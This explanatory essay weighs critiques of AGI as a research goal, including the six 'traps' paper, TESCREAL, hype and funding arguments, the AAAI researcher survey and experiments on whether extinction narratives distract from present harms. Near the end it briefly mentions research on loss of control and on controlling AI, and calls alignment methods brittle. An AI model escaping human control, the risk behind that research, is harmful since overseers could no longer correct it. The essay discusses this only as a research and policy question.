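The fullest case against AGI as a research goal is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

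An "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal. Disputed concepts are not a problem in themselves. Fairness researchers, for example, widely recognise that fairness has incompatible definitions. A lender can approve the same share of applicants from two groups or apply the same credit threshold to both, but it usually cannot do both if the groups' average scores differ. Researchers therefore have to say which kind of fairness they want. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that most people who mention AGI do not say which meaning they intend.

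"Supercharging bad science" is partly a matter of loose language. One 2022 paper treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether this resembled the human faculty. Researchers also often explore many ideas, find one that works, and present the result as if they had set out to test it. A vague hypothesis makes this easier. It is hard to think of a result that would disprove a team's claim that its method is "a step towards AGI".

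"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about values as purely technical. An example is Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence, which looks like neutral mathematics, although any definition of intelligence involves judging which abilities are desirable.

A "goal lottery" occurs when a goal becomes dominant through luck or incentives instead of merit. Most of the field had neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, for decades. It revived in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available. Companies and researchers also chase top scores on popular benchmarks because high scores bring money and prestige. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary even of Chollet's ARC puzzles, because press coverage turned them into another contest for the highest score.

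"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the shortcuts in a program that someone must fix later. A developer who says that a system can do anything can postpone deciding what it is for, who will use it and how to test it. Researchers use at least eight notions of generality, including the number of tasks a system can do, its success with unfamiliar data and the variety of formats it accepts. A system can improve on one of these and get worse on another.

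The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is the routine exclusion of people who use AI or live with its effects, experts in other disciplines, and researchers who cannot afford enough computing power. Photo software from several large companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem remained more than eight years after it was discovered. Even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power of the largest companies, which gives those companies a great advantage in setting the field's goals.

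Most of these problems would exist even if nobody had ever mentioned AGI. The photo software was narrow AI, and researchers chased benchmark scores long before companies promised general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say only that the focus on AGI aggravates them, but they do not compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't. Their case is most convincing for generality debt and computing power, where they identify a specific connection. A system meant to do everything is harder to test than one with a single purpose, and current attempts to build one depend on enormous computing budgets.

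### Specific goals or a better definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals by many methods, and give more people a say in choosing the goals. This could mean dividing computing power more evenly among projects instead of devoting most of it to AGI. They think variety makes the field less likely to repeat its past neglect of deep learning.

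They also consider the reply that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They cannot rule out a better definition in future, and they accept that Morris and colleagues' Levels of AGI avoids some of the traps because it discusses rival definitions openly and separates abilities from risks. However, they argue that AGI appeals as a goal because it gives the field a single vision, which conflicts with pursuing many specific goals. They add that the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field wants a shared aim, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

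The goal of benefiting humanity is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it even more. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can reply that there are established ways to check whether a particular product helps its users, such as a clinical trial of a diagnostic tool. But such a trial tests whether the product meets a specific goal derived from the general one, and researchers can derive specific goals from AGI too. Using the AGI score, for example, they identified long-term memory as a specific problem to solve.

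A shared goal also doesn't have to impose a single method, and Goertzel's early AGI conferences didn't impose one. The current focus on large language models may be due more to their commercial success than to the goal of AGI. If so, dropping the goal would not spread computing power much more evenly.

### Ideology, rhetoric and money

Other critics ask why AGI became such a prominent goal in the first place. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace it to seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL:

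- **Transhumanism** favours using technology to enhance human beings.
- **Extropianism** and **cosmism** look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds.
- **Singularitarianism** expects superhuman AI within the next several decades.
- **Rationalism** is a community that tries to improve how people reason.
- **Effective altruism** uses evidence to look for the best ways to do good.
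- **Longtermism** gives great moral weight to effects on the distant future.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, argues that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. It also argues that the movement's racist, sexist and ableist attitudes persist among people who build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps them avoid accountability.

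In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts that the label identifies some common assumptions in Silicon Valley, but objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both expect AI to transform the world, but Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Brennan argues that the real dispute between Torres and longtermists is about facts. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than someone who doesn't, whatever either thinks about the distant future.

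The origins of a goal are also weak evidence about its merits, since people can pursue a good goal for bad reasons. Gebru and Torres have another argument that does not depend on history. According to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific application, but cannot properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. An engineer can check whether a bridge holds the traffic it was built for, but no one has a complete list of what a general system might do. This is a serious problem. Testers can still look for particular dangers, as OpenAI did when it measured Astra's hacking ability, but such tests cannot show that there are no others.

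AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* focuses more on how people use the idea. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that could solve every problem would seem to justify almost any harm or expense. Its main example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concerns about the climate harm from data centres. He argued that people are bad at coordinating to stop climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. This overlooks the political work of agreeing on a solution and paying for it, which AGI would not remove.

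AI Now also thinks that the promise of AGI gives AI specialists undue authority in other people's fields. In 2023 researchers announced that an automated laboratory had made more than forty new materials, but two materials chemists then found systematic errors in the work. The institute wants nurses, for example, to help decide how hospitals use AI. It also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative as a precedent for spending on ambitious promises. The US government spent a billion dollars on the programme in the 1980s, hoping for broad advances in AI, but it failed by its own standards.

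Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain how a distant promise keeps attracting money. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints people, but "deep hype" concerns a transformation so large and so far off that nobody can check the promise now. Because AGI has no definite use, its backers can change the application or the date without abandoning the promise. Backers of a drug like insulin, which has a definite use, find it hard to recover from a failure.

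A calculation shows why AGI companies appeal to venture capitalists, who expect most of their investments to fail. Suppose a medical imaging company has a 50% chance of being worth $2 billion, and an AGI company has a 1% chance of being worth $1 trillion. Their expected values are $1 billion and $10 billion. The AGI company is still the better bet if its chance is only 0.2%, but not if it is 0.01%. Since nobody can measure such small chances accurately, an optimistic investor can always choose an estimate that justifies investing.

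Belsunces Gonçalves points to the funding round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI announced in April 2025, then the largest ever for a private technology company. But OpenAI was also selling a very popular chatbot, so the size of the round does not show how much investors were paying for the prospect of AGI. The paper is theoretical and does not try to separate that prospect from the existing business. Some of the promises it discusses are also easier to check than its theory suggests. In 2011 Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and anyone who settles on a definition of AGI will soon be able to compare that forecast with the result.

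AI Now and Belsunces Gonçalves argue that warnings of catastrophe help the industry by making its products seem extraordinarily powerful. The warnings may have this effect on some investors and governments. However, in a 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reasonably questions whether companies gain from claims that their technology could end humanity. Warnings can lead to regulation as well as investment, and the critics have not measured which effect is larger.

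### What AI researchers think

The AAAI report also offers some evidence of what researchers want. A panel of 24 experienced researchers produced it between summer 2024 and spring 2025, supplementing their own views with a survey. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part in the survey, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America.

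According to TechSpot, 77% of respondents gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% favoured pursuing AGI directly. In *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher concludes that the field does not agree on AGI as its main goal. That seems right, but the two options are compatible, since a researcher who wants to build AGI safely could choose the first. Most respondents (70%) also opposed stopping AGI research until safety mechanisms were fully in place.

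Many respondents thought that hype was distorting their field. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports that 79% saw a mismatch between public perceptions of AI and reality. Of these, 90% thought the mismatch was hindering research, and 74% of that group said that hype drives the direction of research. These figures imply that about 53% of all those who answered held this last view. This is only an opinion about other people's motives, and it concerns hype about AI in general, not just AGI.

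The survey's best-known result is that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. News reports usually apply this figure to all 475 respondents, but people could choose which topics to answer questions about. For example, only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the same proportion had answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would represent about 112 people.

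The panel listed long-term planning, continual learning and lasting memory of events among the weaknesses of existing systems. GPT-6 Astra has since done very well at ARC-AGI-3 and helped to prove a new mathematical result, so the survey is now poor evidence that AGI is a distant or unrealistic goal, which is how AI Now used it. The 76% may still have been right, because developers have changed their training methods as well as using more computing power, and people still disagree about whether Astra is AGI. AI Now also endorsed the view that AI can only rearrange what people have already created, which is hard to reconcile with new mathematical proofs.

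### Whether fear of AGI crowds out present harms

The complaint about risk research became prominent in 2023, when governments began to discuss human extinction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientist Ben Recht later similarly told Science News that constant claims that AGI is imminent could obscure what AI is already doing to society.

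*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of this idea. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

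Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years and how great their impact would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings. If fear of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about existential risk should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

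| Effect of reading about existential risk | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (P below 0.01) | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
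| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The P values in the table are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69, so three or four results would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After the adjustment, there is clear evidence that the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but no clear evidence that they reduced concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

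Only one result favours the critics: participants in the second experiment gave a lower rating for the impact of immediate harms. The drop of 0.42 is less than 5% of the scale's range and, after adjustment, just misses significance at the 5% level. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the unadjusted figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any drop there was probably very small. One relevant difference, however, is that each participant in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas those in the third rated all of them.

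*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes these experiments to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", but this goes too far. The participants read a few headlines once, while officials and donors may hear about AGI for years. More importantly, people can rate two dangers highly at once, but a foundation that spends money on one has less left for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue separately that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

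Stories of extinction may also have limited influence on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action. They found that concern rises more when messages describe closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health or relationships. If so, talk of AGI is unlikely to have made ordinary voters forget present harms, though it could still have changed the priorities of a few wealthy donors or senior officials.

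The field's history does not fit a simple story of displacement either. The AAAI report describes how academic researchers learned to avoid speculation after earlier promises about AI failed, so philosophers such as Bostrom took up the long-term questions. Researchers concerned with immediate harms got somewhat more support from academic computer science and established conferences on fairness and ethics. The two groups have also worked together against autonomous weapons. In the AAAI survey, 57.86% of those who answered the relevant question said that research on AI ethics lacked resources, and 55.63% wanted the two groups to coordinate better. Such a shortage is compatible with displacement, but it could also mean that both groups have little money compared with the companies building AI.

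### What the distant goal has produced

Defenders of AGI as a goal can point to what its pursuit has achieved. DeepMind set out to build AGI and developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenAI had the same ambition and produced ChatGPT. They can argue that the distant goal gave researchers a reason to keep looking for more general methods when a company with a narrower aim might have stopped at a profitable product.

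These examples do not show that AGI was the best goal. AlphaFold is a specialised system, and The Decoder reports that the AAAI researchers saw it as showing how much specialised AI can do for science. A laboratory with the same funding that aimed only to understand proteins might have built it too. ChatGPT is better evidence for pursuing AGI, because its usefulness comes from its generality, although many of its users would be just as happy with a tool that nobody had described as a step towards AGI.

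The case for focusing on AGI is stronger in safety research. People who worried about future AI asked how to make a system follow its designers' intentions before any system was capable enough to need it. The AAAI report notes that a few years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading model with plain English principles, such as choosing the reply that sounds most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi. In Anthropic's version of this method, a model compares possible answers against written principles, and developers use its judgements to train the model to prefer the better ones. The method can also make today's chatbots less likely to insult people.

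The report also calls current alignment methods "extremely brittle". Stuart Russell, who co-chaired its chapter on ethics and safety, has long warned about losing control of AI, so he had no reason to understate what early work on the problem had achieved. Even a brittle method is evidence against the claim that research on future risks does nothing for the present.

People can also prepare for a danger without defining it exactly. A hospital can store masks and train staff without knowing which virus will cause the next pandemic. Participants in discussions of AGI organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reached strong agreement on the value of "no-regrets" actions that improve preparedness. Better protection for model weights, for example, is useful against ordinary criminals even if AGI never arrives. This argument supports much safety research, but not projects that would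 be useful only if one particular forecast came true.

### How to tell distortion from reasonable emphasis

A growing share of money for AGI risk would not by itself show that research on present harms was losing funding. Suppose foundations spend $100 million a year on AI risks, $60 million of it on present harms. If new donors add $50 million for AGI, the share for present harms falls from 60% to 40%, but research on them has lost no money. If the total instead stays at $100 million and present harms get only $40 million, their share is also 40%, but the research has lost a third of its budget. Investigators therefore need to know what donors would otherwise have funded, which they could learn from grant records and from applicants rejected when a foundation changed its priorities.

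Researchers could trace people's careers in the same way. If most specialists in AGI risk used to work on fairness, privacy or labour, the newer field would be taking experts from the older ones. If most came from companies that build AI, or would otherwise have studied mathematics, work on present harms would have lost few people. Legislators' time is harder to expand than budgets or staff, so it may be the best place to look for displacement. Researchers could check whether bills on biased decisions or deepfakes stalled when hearings on AGI became more common, and compare them with similar bills in places where AGI got little attention.

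For AI research in general, investigators could compare papers that present their results as progress towards AGI with papers on similar methods that do not. If the AGI papers made vaguer predictions or their results failed to replicate more often, that would support the charge of bad science. Reviewers could also give some computing power to promising projects that companies had rejected as irrelevant to AGI. If these projects often did as well as the ones companies chose, the focus on AGI would be wasting opportunities.

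It would also help to see how researchers respond when they are wrong. Someone who studies loss of control because they expect a certain ability by 2028 should say in advance what they would do if it did not appear. A critic who calls the same work a distraction should say which test result would change their mind. Since the Hugging Face attack, some research on controlling AI has concerned a present harm, so a funder would also be wrong to class all of it as speculation.
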